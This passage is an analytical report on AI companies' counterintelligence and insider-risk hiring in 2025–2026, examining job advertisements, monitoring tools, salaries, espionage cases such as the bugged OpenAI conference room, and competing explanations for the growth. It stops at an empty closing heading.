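Much of the spending on security goes on things other than investigators, such as restricting access to offices. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarised. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. There is no published count of Meta's counterintelligence hires, but these precautions suggest that it takes the threat seriously.

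## What the job advertisements and appointments show

Judging by their job advertisements, AI companies mostly hire security investigators whose work includes catching spies but also covers leaks, theft by staff and tampering by suppliers. The post closest to pure counterintelligence is at the Dutch company ASML, for which Ma gave no hiring count.

### The work and who can apply

In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for an investigator to run cases that last for months and may involve employees, outsiders or suppliers. According to OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026), the investigator collects evidence from computer logs, access records, public sources and interviews, and works with lawyers, personnel staff and, when necessary, the police. The investigator also looks for unreported threats and checks suppliers' hardware and software for risks. For example, if servers arrived with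 an unfamiliar chip on a circuit board, the investigator might have to find out who put it there.

OpenAI wants at least eight years of investigative experience, which can be in counterintelligence, insider risk, forensics, cybersecurity or supply-chain security. Someone with eight years of forensic work on bank fraud could apply, but might lack the deep knowledge of geopolitical threats that OpenAI also asks for.

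OpenAI's candidates should also hold a US security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information, or be willing and eligible to get one. 虎嗅网 left out the second option and reported that candidates must already have a clearance. It then argued that people with the right background come almost entirely from intelligence and law enforcement, so AI companies have to poach them. The advertisements don't support this argument, because OpenAI accepts people who have never held a clearance and Anthropic doesn't mention one in either of the two advertisements that 虎嗅网 discussed.

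One of those two is Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*. The investigator works through security alerts, examines logs, interviews employees about sensitive matters and deals with outsiders who target staff. Anthropic asks for five to eight years in insider risk, corporate investigations or a similar field, including three to five years conducting interviews. It also wants experience in either counterintelligence or using public sources to assess threats, and lists experience with counterintelligence investigations and state-backed attackers as a bonus.

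Anthropic seems to have changed its idea of this job. In 2025 it published another advertisement with the same main title, *Insider Risk Investigator*. There it asked for skill in hardware forensics (examining devices for evidence) and gave the aim as protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. The later version replaces hardware forensics with interviewing and lists the assets to protect as "our people, our data, and our infrastructure". That is a step towards counterintelligence, since spies recruit people. But Anthropic may have found its forensics expert and then advertised for the skills it still lacked. The later wording puts people first among the things to protect, though 虎嗅网 took it to mean that the investigator should watch them first.

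The other advertisement, Anthropic's *Security Engineer*, is for a threat-intelligence specialist who follows the hacking groups most likely to attack an AI company. The engineer analyzes malicious software, searches Anthropic's systems for intruders, and exchanges information with other companies and governments. Anthropic wants at least five years of experience in such work, detailed knowledge of particular state or criminal groups, and the ability to write reliable software in Python. For a more senior post in the same field, *Principal Threat Intelligence Lead*, it wanted at least 15 years.

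ASML advertised for a *Regional Intelligence Liaison Officer South-East Asia (SEA)* in Taiwan to carry out "human and digital counterintelligence investigations" into industrial espionage, sabotage and insider threats. The officer protects ASML and its customers and suppliers, gathers information from contacts in intelligence agencies, and tries to work out what foreign intelligence services can do and what they intend.

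ASML asks for at least ten years in counterintelligence and intelligence-led operations, both "defensive and offensive". Offensive counterintelligence includes turning a hostile service's agents or feeding it false information. Private companies rarely do this, so ASML presumably wants former government officers. It also asks for "<5 years" in the police, the armed forces or a government agency, which literally means less than five but may be a mistake for at least five. The technical requirements include access-control systems and technical surveillance countermeasures (searching rooms for hidden microphones and cameras). ASML doesn't mention a security clearance.

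ASML was looking for such people well before the scandals of autumn 2026. In 2025 it advertised for a *Senior Intelligence Analyst* with much the same duties at its Dutch headquarters. The Taiwan advertisement seems to be partly copied from the Dutch one, because in one place it still calls the successful candidate "the Senior Intelligence Analyst".

Nvidia's closest equivalent is the *Insider Threat Detection Engineer*, a vacancy open until at least 21 August 2026, nearly three months before Huang resigned. The engineer writes software to detect unusual copying, sharing or access, and investigates what it finds. Nvidia wants at least seven years' experience in insider threat, digital forensics or a related field, and the ability to program. The advertisement doesn't mention counterintelligence, foreign governments or a security clearance. Nvidia also wants engineers to "avoid assumptions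 about intent", which is sensible in an inquiry that could lead to an innocent person losing their job, but a counterintelligence officer eventually has to establish intent.

### The monitoring tools

Most of these advertisements name the same kinds of software:

- Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from across a company's systems into one place, where investigators can search them.
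- Data-loss prevention (DLP) software watches for sensitive files leaving the company, for example by email or on a memory stick, and can block them.
- User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software learns what each account normally does and raises an alert when that changes.

Suppose a chip designer who usually opens ten files a day opens 900 on a Sunday. The UEBA software raises an alert, the DLP records show whether she sent any of the files to a private account, and the SIEM logs help the investigator check whether someone else was using her password. But the investigator has to talk to people to find out whether she is working for a foreign government, collecting material for her next job or backing up her work before a holiday.

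These tools would also miss an engineer who explains a training method to a new friend over dinner, because no file leaves the company. A company that relied only on them could be good at catching careless thieves but still vulnerable to spies.

| Post | Minimum experience | Monitoring tools named | Clearance | Counterintelligence experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator | 8 years | SIEM, DLP, UEBA | Held, or eligible for one | One of several accepted fields |
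| Anthropic, insider-risk investigator | 5 years | SIEM, DLP, UEBA | Not mentioned | Useful but optional |
| Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer | 5 years | SIEM | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Nvidia, insider-threat detection engineer | 7 years | SIEM, DLP, UEBA | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ASML, regional intelligence liaison officer | 10 years | None of the three | Not mentioned | Required |

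### From three years' experience to eight

虎嗅网 compared the OpenAI investigator's job with one from early 2024 and concluded that ordinary investigators were no longer good enough for the company. The earlier advertisement, for an *Insider Risk Investigator*, is dated 9 January, with no year, but OpenAI had listed the same job on another job board by May 2024. The job required three years' experience, and the investigator would spot suspicious activity by staff, investigate it with the legal and personnel departments, and help stop data leaving the company.

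OpenAI described the job as part of its "commitment to the White House", most likely the voluntary promises on AI safety and security that several AI companies made in July 2023. The advertisement does not mention foreign spies, and MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* presented the job mainly as a way to catch leakers.

The two advertisements are for jobs of different rank, so the differences between them don't show that OpenAI raised its standards. Several other OpenAI advertisements help to separate the effect of rank from any change in standards.

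In September 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator who specialised in public sources, again with three years' experience. By January 2025 it was asking for five years for the ordinary investigator's job, in a new version of *Insider Risk Investigator*. By August 2025 it had advertised the senior post, *Senior Global Security Investigator*, asking for eight years. In 2026 it still asked for only five years in *Security Engineer Insider Threat Detection and Response*.

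| Date online | OpenAI post | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Insider-risk investigator | 3 years |
| September 2024 | Insider-risk investigator, public sources | 3 years |
| January 2025 | Insider-risk investigator | 5 years |
| August 2025 | Senior global security investigator | 8 years |
| May 2026 | Senior global security investigator | 8 years |
| 2026 | Insider-threat engineer | 5 years |

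The two advertisements for an insider-risk investigator are the fairest comparison, and the requirement rose from three years in the first to five in the second. This suggests that OpenAI raised its standards somewhat during 2024, although a manager with too many applications from beginners might have made the same change. The rest of the gap between three and eight years probably reflects the higher rank of the later job.

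OpenAI was asking for eight years of experience by August 2025, over a year before US authorities arrested the engineer accused of bugging its conference room, so that case can't be the reason for the requirement. The September 2024 advertisement already asked for familiarity with counterintelligence methods. Ma gave no OpenAI figure for 2024, but the company was evidently looking for people with this background and may well have hired at least one that year.

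### Advisers, directors and staff

Articles about this hiring often name prominent former officials, but most of them aren't employees of the companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and board members oversee managers rather than carry out investigations.

David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, advise Anthropic as members of its national security advisory council. Anthropic (2025) named them among the council's first 11 members on 27 August 2025. The council's stated purpose is to help the US and its allies keep a technological lead, partly by finding uses for AI in areas such as intelligence analysis. Luber spent part of his 38-year government career working on state-backed hackers and could give useful advice about them, but Anthropic didn't mention protecting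 its own secrets in the announcement.

Aristedes Mahairas is the only one of the four on a company's staff. He spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI hired him in August 2025 as its global head of corporate security.

Ma's figures are for "employees", so they should not include Nakasone, Cohen and Luber. Mahairas could be one of OpenAI's nine hires in 2025, if the count included the head of a department that also handles guards and door passes. If Anthropic's 14 for that year included Cohen and Luber by mistake, the figures understate its growth, because the correct number would be 12 and the rise to 33 in 2026 would be 2.75-fold instead of 2.4-fold.

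The Financial Times report of 24 November 2026, by Patrick McGee and Rafe Rosner-Uddin, covered less prominent recruits. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI had hired from the CIA, while Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence had gone into internal-risk roles. Constantin does not say how many recruits there were or when they started, and names only one employee, Mahairas, who came from the FBI.

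In statements to the newspaper, OpenAI described protecting its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance", and Anthropic said that it had strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. According to Constantin, neither company confirmed or denied recruiting from the agencies. The report fits well with Anthropic's advertisements for insider-risk investigators but is harder to connect with any particular job at OpenAI, because Constantin doesn't say what the former CIA staff do there.

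The former intelligence staff hired by AI companies may not all work in security. *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026), from Intelligence Online, a French news service that covers intelligence, links the rush to hire them to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A former CIA officer who knows how the agency buys software could be very useful to a sales team.

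### Protests and threats of violence

Some of the companies' intelligence work has little to do with secrets. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic's security staff were monitoring activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He drew on job advertisements and a 2025 podcast with two Anthropic security managers and the head of Samdesk, which sells alerts about unfolding events to Anthropic.

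One of the managers, Keon Ellison, described an executive's trip to a large city where a protest was planned. Samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the protest forward, and the security team brought the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Boguslaw also quoted an August advertisement for an "enterprise intelligence specialist", whose duties included tracking "activism" along with terrorism, crime and foreign states' targeting of the AI industry. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

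Anthropic's advertisement for someone to lead its security intelligence programme supports part of this account. It listed activism, insider risk and state targeting of AI companies together as threats to track. This makes it fairly clear that Anthropic follows protests and asks some of the same staff to follow foreign spies.

Boguslaw has less evidence for his stronger claim, that the company is building an extensive system to watch its critics. In his one detailed example of a protest, an executive ends up using a different door, and arranging that is ordinary work for a bodyguard. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time". It has also reported people to the police, including a man who told its chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking. Most companies would probably report such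 a message, and the case shows little about how Anthropic treats peaceful protesters.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* is for someone to search social media and other sources for physical threats to its executives, employees and buildings. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Analyst* describes a single team that handles intelligence, investigations, bodyguards, travel security, workplace safety and crisis management. A former intelligence officer on that team might investigate a suspicious job applicant or a stalker.

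### How much of this is counterintelligence

The ASML officer would spend most of the time finding and stopping spies, which is counterintelligence in the strict sense. OpenAI's senior investigator would do this in some cases, as would Anthropic's insider-risk investigator when an outsider seemed to be behind an employee's behaviour. Anthropic also advertised for a *Geopolitical Intelligence Analyst* to assess state threats to its people and intellectual property. The analyst might warn colleagues that a certain country wants Anthropic's model weights, and leave others to find anyone copying them.

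Threat-intelligence engineers are harder to classify. State-backed hackers who break in to copy model weights are spying by any ordinary definition, so tracking them could reasonably count as counterintelligence. But the same engineers also track criminals who only want a ransom. OpenAI's threat-intelligence team, which has the *Technical Threat Investigator* role, also deals with people who misuse the company's models.

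Leak investigations overlap with spying in a similar way. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* role requires at least eight years' experience and involves protecting unreleased products and their supply chain. Someone who photographs a prototype in a factory might be working for a competitor or just want to sell the picture to a gadget website.

Companies have a practical reason to combine these jobs. When 900 files leave the network on a Sunday, nobody knows at first whether the case involves a spy, a disgruntled engineer or a stolen password, and a team that handled only one of these would have to pass most of its cases on. This makes a count of counterintelligence staff hard to interpret, even if everyone counted does some counterintelligence. If the 33 people Anthropic recruited in 2026 spent a fifth of their time on suspected spying, they would do the work of about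 seven full-time counterintelligence officers.

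## What the jobs pay

A counterintelligence job at OpenAI or Anthropic probably pays a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000, plus company shares. This estimate is based on the companies' job advertisements, because the range Ma took from Revelio Labs, $200,000 to $500,000, covers only "most" salaries and has no median.

### Where the range comes from

Ma didn't say whether the range reflects advertised pay or Revelio's estimates of what staff earn. Advertised pay seems more likely. Kumar, who probably worked from the Reuters article, wrote that the companies were offering these salaries, and $500,000 is the most that OpenAI has advertised for its senior investigator. Neither clue is conclusive, since estimates rounded to the nearest $100,000 could easily give the same range.

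If the range does come from advertisements, Revelio must have used the ends of the advertised ranges instead of the midpoints it uses for its public statistics, because even in San Francisco the midpoint for OpenAI's senior investigator is only $441,500. Revelio's range would then run from the least a company might pay for a junior job to the most it might pay for a senior one, and few people would earn either amount.

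### What a recruit can expect

In February 2026 OpenAI advertised the senior investigator's job in San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Washington at $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares, with the note "Multiple Ranges". A later copy of the advertisement, for San Francisco alone, lists $383,000 to $500,000. The first range therefore combines several narrower ones, and its low end doesn't apply in San Francisco.

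The bottom of the senior investigator's range, $230,400, is probably the starting salary for a lower grade in a cheaper part of the country, judging by two other OpenAI advertisements. *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* (2025) lists a base salary of $325,000 to $405,000 in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, 90 percent of that in a second group of places, and 80 percent in a third. *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, a San Francisco job, pays $288,000 to $425,000, and 80 percent of $288,000 is exactly $230,400.

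OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026) offers the same range, $230,400 to $425,000, and is open to remote workers. OpenAI notes that base pay may depend on location, knowledge, skills and experience. Someone with nine years of fraud investigations would barely meet the senior investigator's minimum of eight years and would probably start near the bottom of the local range. A former head of an FBI counterintelligence squad might start near the top, particularly with a rival offer. But a company that started everyone at the top couldn't give them raises without promoting them.

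虎嗅网 reported pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer, and the Effective Altruism website lists the same range. Some related jobs pay less. Pay for OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* starts at $230,000, and the job board that carried OpenAI's February advertisement lists Anthropic's protective intelligence analyst at $175,000 to $220,000. The table shows base salaries for six jobs that involve at least some work against spies, leaks or hostile groups.

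| Post | Advertised base salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator | $230,400–$500,000 | $365,200 |
| OpenAI, secure manufacturing investigator | $288,000–$425,000 | $356,500 |
| OpenAI, insider-threat engineer | $266,000–$385,000 | $325,500 |
| OpenAI, technical threat investigator | $230,000–$385,000 | $307,500 |
| Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | $362,500 |
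| Anthropic, protective intelligence analyst | $175,000–$220,000 | $197,500 |

The median of the six midpoints is about $340,000. This is a rough guide to typical pay, because six vacancies are a small sample, a company may hire five people for one vacancy and nobody for another, and recruits may negotiate salaries well away from the midpoint. Still, five of the six midpoints lie between $300,000 and $370,000, so a typical salary close to $500,000 looks very unlikely.

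### Base salary and total compensation

All these figures are for base salary, which excludes bonuses and company shares. Anthropic tells applicants that its package includes shares and benefits, and OpenAI offers shares and, for eligible staff, performance bonuses. The advertisements don't give the value of the shares, which could be a large part of total pay.

Suppose an investigator has a base salary of $340,000 and receives shares worth $800,000, spread evenly over four years. Her total compensation is $540,000 a year before any bonus. If the share price doubles, her compensation rises to $740,000 a year, and if the price halves, it falls to $440,000. Two investigators on the same salary could therefore have very different pay if one joined a year before the other.

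虎嗅网 reported that the top heads of corporate security earn $1 million to $4 million a year, including shares. It named no source and referred to leading companies in general, so the figure may not apply to AI companies. The figure isn't comparable with the $500,000 in Fortune's headline, because it includes shares and describes people who run whole departments. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security, but Constantin gave no figure for his pay.

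虎嗅网 put "a million a year" in its headline without naming a currency. Only the department heads would earn a million dollars, but at roughly seven Chinese yuan to the dollar, even a salary of $200,000 comes to 1.4 million yuan.

### The salaries in rupees

Indian readers may have seen the same range in crore, a unit of ten million. At 94 rupees to the dollar, $200,000 is 1.88 crore rupees and $500,000 is 4.7 crore. A range of "2 to 4.7 crore" for these jobs is therefore most likely the Revelio range with the lower end rounded up.

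Kumar reported 1.8 to 4.5 crore, which implies a rate of 90 rupees to the dollar. The difference from the higher rate is about 4 percent and does not reflect a difference in what the companies pay. The five crore in Kumar's headline would require a rate of 100 rupees to the dollar.

These are US salaries converted to rupees, and they don't indicate what an investigator in Bengaluru would earn. OpenAI advertised its senior job in four US cities, where the recruit would also pay US prices for rent and groceries. A salary of $200,000 buys much less in San Francisco than its equivalent, 1.88 crore rupees, buys in India.

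### Compared with government pay

OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from the CIA, the FBI and other US agencies, so federal pay is the obvious comparison. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most career federal staff, tops out at just under $200,000 in 2026, for the highest grade in the most expensive cities. FBI agents are paid on this scale, and the CIA has its own system but pays at broadly the same levels. Senior federal executives can earn up to a little under $230,000.

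The bottom of Revelio's range is therefore about the most a career investigator can normally earn in government. A salary of $340,000 would be around 70 percent above that ceiling, and OpenAI's minimum of $383,000 for a senior investigator in San Francisco would be nearly double. Most officials earn less than the ceiling, so many would gain even more by moving.

Federal jobs have advantages besides salary. An FBI agent can generally retire on a pension at 50 after 20 years of service, so leaving after 15 years could be expensive. An agent who has already qualified can collect the pension and a company salary together. AI companies therefore have a particularly good chance of attracting people in their fifties, who are also the most likely to have the experience the companies want.

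### Compared with other security staff

Former intelligence officers don't seem to earn much more than the engineers they work with. OpenAI offers $266,000 to $445,000 for a *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* and $293,000 to $385,000 for a *Security Engineer, Detection and Response*, who looks for intruders in the company's systems. Anthropic pays $300,000 to $405,000 for the equivalent of the second job. The midpoints are between $339,000 and $356,000, close to the $340,000 for the six jobs in the table.

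OpenAI's senior investigator is an exception, at least in San Francisco. The range there is $383,000 to $500,000, higher than the $347,000 to $490,000 in OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead*, although the lead presumably has more responsibility. OpenAI may be paying extra for a rare mix of skills, an understanding of both foreign governments and computer logs. The secure manufacturing investigator also needs eight years' experience, but the midpoint of the pay range is $85,000 lower.

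Technical skill may affect pay more than an intelligence background. The midpoint of the pay range for Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer, who has to write software, is $165,000 higher than for its protective intelligence analyst. OpenAI's *Corporate Security Program Manager* pays only $216,000 to $240,000. A security clearance doesn't obviously raise pay. Anthropic listed a Top Secret clearance as an advantage for another threat-related job, which pays $300,000 to $320,000. The threat-intelligence engineer could earn more than that without a clearance.

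All of these salaries are well below the highest at the same companies. Business Today's *From engineers to product managers* (2026) reported salaries at Anthropic of up to 13.02 crore rupees, or about $1.4 million. The best-paid staff had the title "member of technical staff", which covers many engineers and researchers. The $500,000 in Fortune's headline is striking for a former government officer but much less unusual at a leading AI company.

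Some other technology companies offer less than the $500,000 salaries that investigators may read about. On the job board that carried OpenAI's advertisement, Elon Musk's company xAI offered $200,000 to $340,000 for a detection and response engineer and $140,000 to $180,000 for a senior security analyst. Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, offered $126,400 to $225,000 for a job that combines threat investigations with protecting executives.

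### Whether there is a shortage

Christopher Falkenberg told Reuters that demand exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. He heads a security firm that companies might hire if they can't find their own investigators. 虎嗅网 argued that the scarcity of such people had pushed up their pay, but high salaries alone don't show a shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic pay most technical staff far more than the government does, and would probably do the same for investigators even if they had plenty of applicants. A shortage should make pay rise faster for investigators than for similar staff, or force companies to hire less experienced people.

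There is little sign of an unusual rise in pay. 虎嗅网 compared the senior investigator's salary with the $140,000 to $275,000 it said OpenAI offered an insider-risk investigator in early 2024. A copy of the earlier advertisement lists $225,000 to $275,000, so 虎嗅网 may have used another version or made a mistake. Either way, the top of the range rose from $275,000 to $500,000, but much of that increase reflects the later job's higher rank.

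The insider-threat engineer's job allows a better comparison because its title stayed the same. The top salary fell from $405,000 in November 2025 to $385,000 in the 2026 advertisement. The later advertisement is open to both mid-level and senior candidates, so a different mix of grades may explain the small fall. Even so, a company struggling to fill the job would be more likely to raise the top salary than to lower it.

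The rise in OpenAI's experience requirements also fits poorly with a severe shortage, because employers that can't find enough candidates usually relax their requirements.

The best evidence for Falkenberg's view is how long OpenAI has advertised the senior investigator's job. OpenAI had listed it by August 2025, and Ma described it as still open in November 2026. If this was one vacancy, OpenAI had failed to fill it for 15 months. But OpenAI may have hired several people through the same advertisement and left it up to find more, which would fit its 22 counterintelligence hires in 2026.

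Advertised salaries could also fail to show a shortage, since a company can give a sought-after recruit twice as many shares without changing the advertised salary. And Falkenberg was talking about people with relevant experience, who are a small part of the security workforce. The unusually high pay for OpenAI's senior investigator in San Francisco suggests that he may be right about the most experienced people. The advertised salaries give little reason to think that more junior investigators and threat-intelligence staff are harder to find than other security engineers.

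## What explains the rise in hiring

The companies' growth and the rising value of what they have to protect probably explain most of the rise in counterintelligence hiring. Spying on AI companies is a real problem and may well be getting worse, but there is little public evidence of an increase, and the two best-known cases came too late to explain a year of hiring.

### The evidence for a growing threat

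A New York Times investigation published on 2 December 2026 found that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS. The newspaper drew on court records and over 20 interviews with company staff, security specialists and former law enforcement personnel. It blamed China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

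That summary's only figure for a rise at an AI company comes from a member of Google's security team, who estimated that suspected honey traps (romantic approaches by spies) had nearly doubled over the last year. In one case, a woman approached a Google AI engineer at a New York gym, said she came from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy.

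The estimate is hard to interpret without the number of incidents, since a rise from five to nine would also be nearly a doubling. Staff may also have become more alert. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave employees advice on spies this year, such as avoiding strangers at industry events or not drinking alone in hotel bars. An engineer who had just read that advice might report a conversation he would have forgotten a year earlier.

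Reports of suspicious contacts can fall while real incidents rise. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies and universities with access to classified work, received about 32,000 such reports in one year and just over 22,000 in the next, a fall of about 30 percent. But the incidents in which it concluded that foreigners were seeking sensitive information or technology rose about 7 percent, from about 2,700 to 2,900. Counterintelligence hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI grew much faster, more than doubling. The agency's figures cover much more than AI and end in September 2025, so they could easily miss a sharp rise in incidents at a few AI companies in 2026.

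In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony is expert opinion and doesn't measure the threat, but it shows that people who knew the subject were worried months before the autumn scandals. The head of Strider told the Financial Times that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. He may be right, but his company sells intelligence on state-backed threats, so he has a commercial interest in that view.

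On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he stole over 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI infrastructure to benefit China. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. The case proves that such theft happens, but Ding copied the files in 2022 and 2023, so it offers little evidence on whether the threat grew in 2026.

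### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

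US authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* includes a still from security footage, captioned as showing him planting a device on 5 October. OpenAI had found the first recorder by then, so either there was a second one or the caption has the wrong date. The Justice Department calls the first "Recording Device 1", which suggests there was a second.

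Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, but officials' statements went well beyond the charge against him. The director of national intelligence spoke of "foreign threats", and the FBI director called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". An engineer might bug a meeting room for a foreign government, for a competitor, or to find out whether his own team is about to lose its funding.

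On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Tse said there was not enough evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

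Prosecutors say they are still investigating and don't yet know what Alfozan meant to do with hundreds of audio files found on his computer. The day after the ruling, they asked the court to return him to custody, partly because of his extensive communications with Saudi officials. A bail decision mainly concerns whether a defendant will return for trial, so neither the release nor the attempt to reverse it shows whether he was a spy.

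### False applicants at Anthropic

Anthropic's warning about job applicants with false identities is stronger evidence in one respect, because the company told investors that this had already happened. A company that invents such a claim in a stock-market filing risks lawsuits. But companies also list many risks in these filings, because investors are more likely to sue over a danger they left out than over one that never materialised. The passages Constantin quoted don't specify how many applicants used false identities or who sent them.

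Many false applicants may have no interest in model weights. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs, according to a December headline on the US news site Nextgov. US authorities say that North Korea places people in remote technology jobs largely to earn foreign currency. Companies still have to catch applicants who only want the salary, because they could steal data later. A count of counterintelligence staff could well include the investigators who check applicants' identities.

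Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on employees, but the warning isn't evidence that any have done so.

### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed, and resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. US officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and on 1 December Jensen Huang wrote to House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy.

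Nvidia's board looked into whether the affair had compromised company secrets, according to *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026). On 23 November the board restored Huang to his post, at President Trump's behest according to *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026). The relationship is therefore established, but her work for Chinese intelligence remains an allegation, and none of these accounts reports proof that she obtained any secrets.

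### Why the dates matter

Neither the recording device nor the affair can explain much of the hiring in 2026. If OpenAI hired at a steady pace, about 19 or 20 of its 22 counterintelligence recruits had already started when staff found the recorder. The other two or three had probably applied by then, because filling a security job usually takes more than a few weeks, including advertising, interviews, background checks and the recruit's notice period.

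The two cases do explain the news coverage, and readers who saw the scandals and the hiring figures together could easily assume that one caused the other.

Earlier incidents fit the dates better. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details about the design of its technology, though not from the systems where the company builds its models. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public or the police, because its executives did not think a foreign government was involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager there, later warned the board in a memo that OpenAI was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. Such warnings could have led to more hiring once the company had the money, but no public record connects them to particular jobs.

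### Other explanations

Company growth is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. Counterintelligence hiring at Anthropic roughly kept pace with its headcount, and any faster growth in such hiring at OpenAI could be due to chance, so the figures would look much the same if the threat to each employee had stayed constant. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its staff, which gives thieves more reason to target the company and gives the company more reason to protect itself, even if the number of thieves stays the same.

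Intelligence Online offers a commercial explanation. It reported that AI companies' market values were at risk of falling and that contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies looked like a convenient way to support their businesses. The companies were therefore recruiting senior former officials who could win such contracts and reassure the administration. This is a plausible reason to appoint a well-known former spy chief, but it seems less likely to explain the hiring of investigators who review door-access records, since that work has no obvious connection to sales.

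Government contracts could still lead to real counterintelligence hiring. US rules require companies that handle classified information to run an insider-threat programme under a named senior official, so a company that wins classified work may have to hire people to protect that information. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI's senior investigator needs a security clearance or eligibility for one.

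Some of the recruits may mainly protect executives. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on Huang's personal safety in its 2026 financial year, according to 虎嗅网, and the job advertisements show that Anthropic and OpenAI also want staff to watch for physical threats. These people would appear in the counts only if Revelio Labs or Reuters used a broad definition of counterintelligence. Even under a strict definition, some cases would be hard to classify. For instance, US prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking employees of the software company Palantir, and a company facing such a threat would want both a bodyguard and a counterintelligence officer.

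The last explanation is that companies are replacing help they used to get from the government. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce Departments, began work in early 2023 and had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people who spoke to the New York Times. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology.

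The strike force prosecuted people, while company investigators check job applicants and question staff, so neither can easily do the other's work. Closing the strike force could still have raised hiring indirectly by making thieves less afraid of prison. The timing fits, since Trump took office in January 2025 and hiring rose most in 2026. But 25 cases across all kinds of technology were probably only a modest deterrent.

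Other kinds of government help grew in 2026. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology, including by helping them vet staff. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. In December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the National Security Agency was also working with the companies. More help of this kind could even lead companies to hire more former officials, because companies need staff who can receive classified warnings and know how to act on them.

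These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns in the data.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Growing threat | Confirmed spying attempts per employee rose before hiring did, and slower-growing AI companies hired more investigators too |
| Company growth | Hiring for counterintelligence rose no faster than hiring for legal, finance and other security work |
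| Sales to agencies | Recruits work near Washington, hold clearances and started shortly before or after a contract |
| Executive protection | Recruits mostly deal with travel, homes and threats against individuals |
| Less government help | Hiring rose soon after the strike force closed, mainly at companies that had worked with it |

Revelio could probably supply some of this evidence from the profiles it already has, including the month each person started, where they work and what they did before. Google would be a useful comparison, because it faces similar spies but was already very large before 2024. The most valuable evidence is a log of confirmed attempts to recruit staff or plant spies, but only the companies have that, and they have good reasons to keep it private.

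Counts for 2027 will show whether the autumn scandals also increased counterintelligence hiring. If they did, it should grow much faster than total staff, most clearly at Nvidia.

### Whether the new staff protect the companies

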